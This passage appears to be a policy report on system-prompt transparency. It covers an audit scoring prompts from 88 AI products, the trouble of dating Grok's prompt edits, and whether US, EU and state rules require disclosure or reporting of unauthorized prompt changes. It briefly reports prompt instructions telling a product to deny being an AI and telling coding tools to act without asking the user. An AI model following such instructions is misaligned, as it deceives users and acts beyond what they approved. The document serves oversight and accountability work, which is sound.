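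Reading a whole system prompt takes more work than it used to. Lin and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000, or roughly 5,000 words, in late 2025. Their audit of prompts from 88 AI products shows that reading them carefully takes a lot of work.

The audit used eight categories, including honesty, privacy, user safety and political neutrality. A sentence scored +1 in a category if it protected users and −1 if it worked against them. For example, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" scored −1 for transparency about the AI's identity. The audit excluded instructions that only define what a product does.

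The scoring had three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 went through each prompt and proposed sentences and scores.
2. Six trained people checked the proposals and could add sentences that Claude had missed. In a trial on 20 sentences, their pairwise agreement was 0.933.
3. Three experts reviewed the remaining cases and kept a −1 only if all of them agreed.

The final data contain 2,346 protective scores and 74 problematic ones. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, though only 24% had one in every category. About 39% had at least one problematic instruction. Some of these instructions told coding tools to act without first asking the user.

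Anthropic's products averaged 62 protective instructions and almost no problematic ones, the best result of any company. The method may have favored Anthropic, since its prompts are long and longer prompts have more room for protective sentences. An Anthropic model also made the first selection, although people reviewed its choices.

The results for Grok are weak evidence that publication improves behaviour. The number of problematic scores was 4 for Grok 1 and 6 for Grok 2, fell to zero by Grok 4, and rose to 2 for Grok 4.2. xAI was publishing its prompts when it released Grok 4 and had stopped updating the published versions by Grok 4.2. But the count was already falling before Grok 4, and the later rise of two instructions could easily be chance.

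All the prompts came from public collections that include leaks, so some may be out of date or wrong. The researchers found another copy of the same product's prompt for 50 of the 88, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. They attribute the low overlap mainly to the copies having different dates and to some collectors leaving out tool instructions. Their summary mentions 3,249 instructions, but the detailed results give 2,420 scores for 1,818 passages.

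An audit like this can find bad instructions that a company has kept for months, but it is poorly suited to finding an unauthorized edit because it examines one copy of each prompt. The rule requiring three experts to agree protects companies from unfair accusations but makes it more likely that a subtle line will pass. A reader looking for tampering would do better to check every change, including those that look harmless.

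### Which version was active?

Readers can also confuse one incident with another. Neumann, Pi and Singh reproduce several of xAI's edits from GitHub, yet they write that xAI attributed Grok's hate speech in July 2025 to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. xAI gave that explanation for the May incident and blamed a code update for the one in July. If specialists can confuse the two, casual readers probably will too.

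Neumann, Sargeant and Singh conclude that frequent edits also make it hard to reconstruct which version of a prompt was active at a particular time. Grok's prompts from July 2025 are an example, even though GitHub stores an exact time for each commit. Neumann, Pi and Singh date the removal of the "politically incorrect" line to 9 July, while The Verge reported that it was gone on the evening of 8 July, US time. Both dates are probably right, because it was already 9 July in Germany, where the study's lead author works.

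It is less clear when the line returned. The New York Times gave 15 July, but Neumann, Pi and Singh show a commit dated 12 July that allowed "politically incorrect" answers again. The two sources may describe different products, or xAI may have uploaded the text three days before it took effect. Someone trying to explain an answer Grok gave on 13 July would need to know which is true.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh recommend that developers keep numbered versions of their prompts and document the reason for each change. These records would also help someone investigating a rogue employee. An edit without a recorded reason would stand out, and the investigator could check whether a recorded reason was true.

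### What the rules require

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh searched for government documents that explicitly deal with system prompts and found eight, from Australia, Britain, Singapore, the European Union and the United States. According to their descriptions, none of the eight requires chatbot developers to publish their prompts. The eight do not include two recent state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

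| Rule | Does it ask for system prompts? | Does it ask for reports of unauthorized prompt changes? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of July 2025 | No, but companies may offer them as evidence | No |
| US budget-office guidance of December 2025 | Only as an optional request by the agency buying the AI | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for evaluators of the most advanced models | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
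| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |

The US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A vendor may disclose its system prompt to show that it is open about ideological judgments, but it may use specifications, test results or other documents instead. This is weaker than the rules in some governments that, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh, require vendors to disclose system prompts.

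The order prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". On a plain reading, a company could keep a partisan line in its prompt if users could easily see it. That gives vendors a small incentive to publish. The word "intentionally" could also lead to disputes over blame, since a company could argue that it did not intend a line added by a rogue employee.

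The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance lists four things agencies must request from any vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. System prompts are on a second list, of extra information an agency may want for a particular use. If a reseller has added its own system prompt, the agency can ask about that too.

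The vendor would give the prompt to the agency, and the guidance contains nothing about publishing it. Under the guidance, agencies should consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but a vendor could reasonably think that changing one sentence of the prompt doesn't count. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

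An agency's copy could still be useful after an incident, because the vendor couldn't alter it. But the copy would show the prompt supplied for government use, which might differ from the one in the public chatbot.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, has considered going further. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes a March 2026 draft that would require contractors to notify the government of certain changes to their AI systems. If those changes included prompt edits, this draft would come closer than the other American proposals to a duty to report them. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised draft protects trade secrets and exempts language models built into common commercial products. The agency accepted written comments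 on the revised draft until 3 August 2026.

The EU published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, the code's chapter on the riskiest models calls for a "model specification", a document that includes the system prompt, the model's intended principles and the topics it should refuse. Developers give this document to the teams that evaluate the model but need not publish it.

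The code doesn't call for numbered versions, a change log or a new evaluation after an edit, so evaluators could be working from an outdated prompt. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, but an unauthorized edit would count only if its consequences were serious enough.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include unauthorized changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury. An edit to a system prompt would count only if it led to another kind of incident on the law's list, such as catastrophic harm.

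New York's RAISE Act is also about catastrophic harm, and its requirement to report safety incidents is unlikely to cover an edit that only makes a chatbot repeat a conspiracy theory. If both laws had been in force in May 2025, xAI could probably have restored Grok's old prompt without telling either state about the edit.
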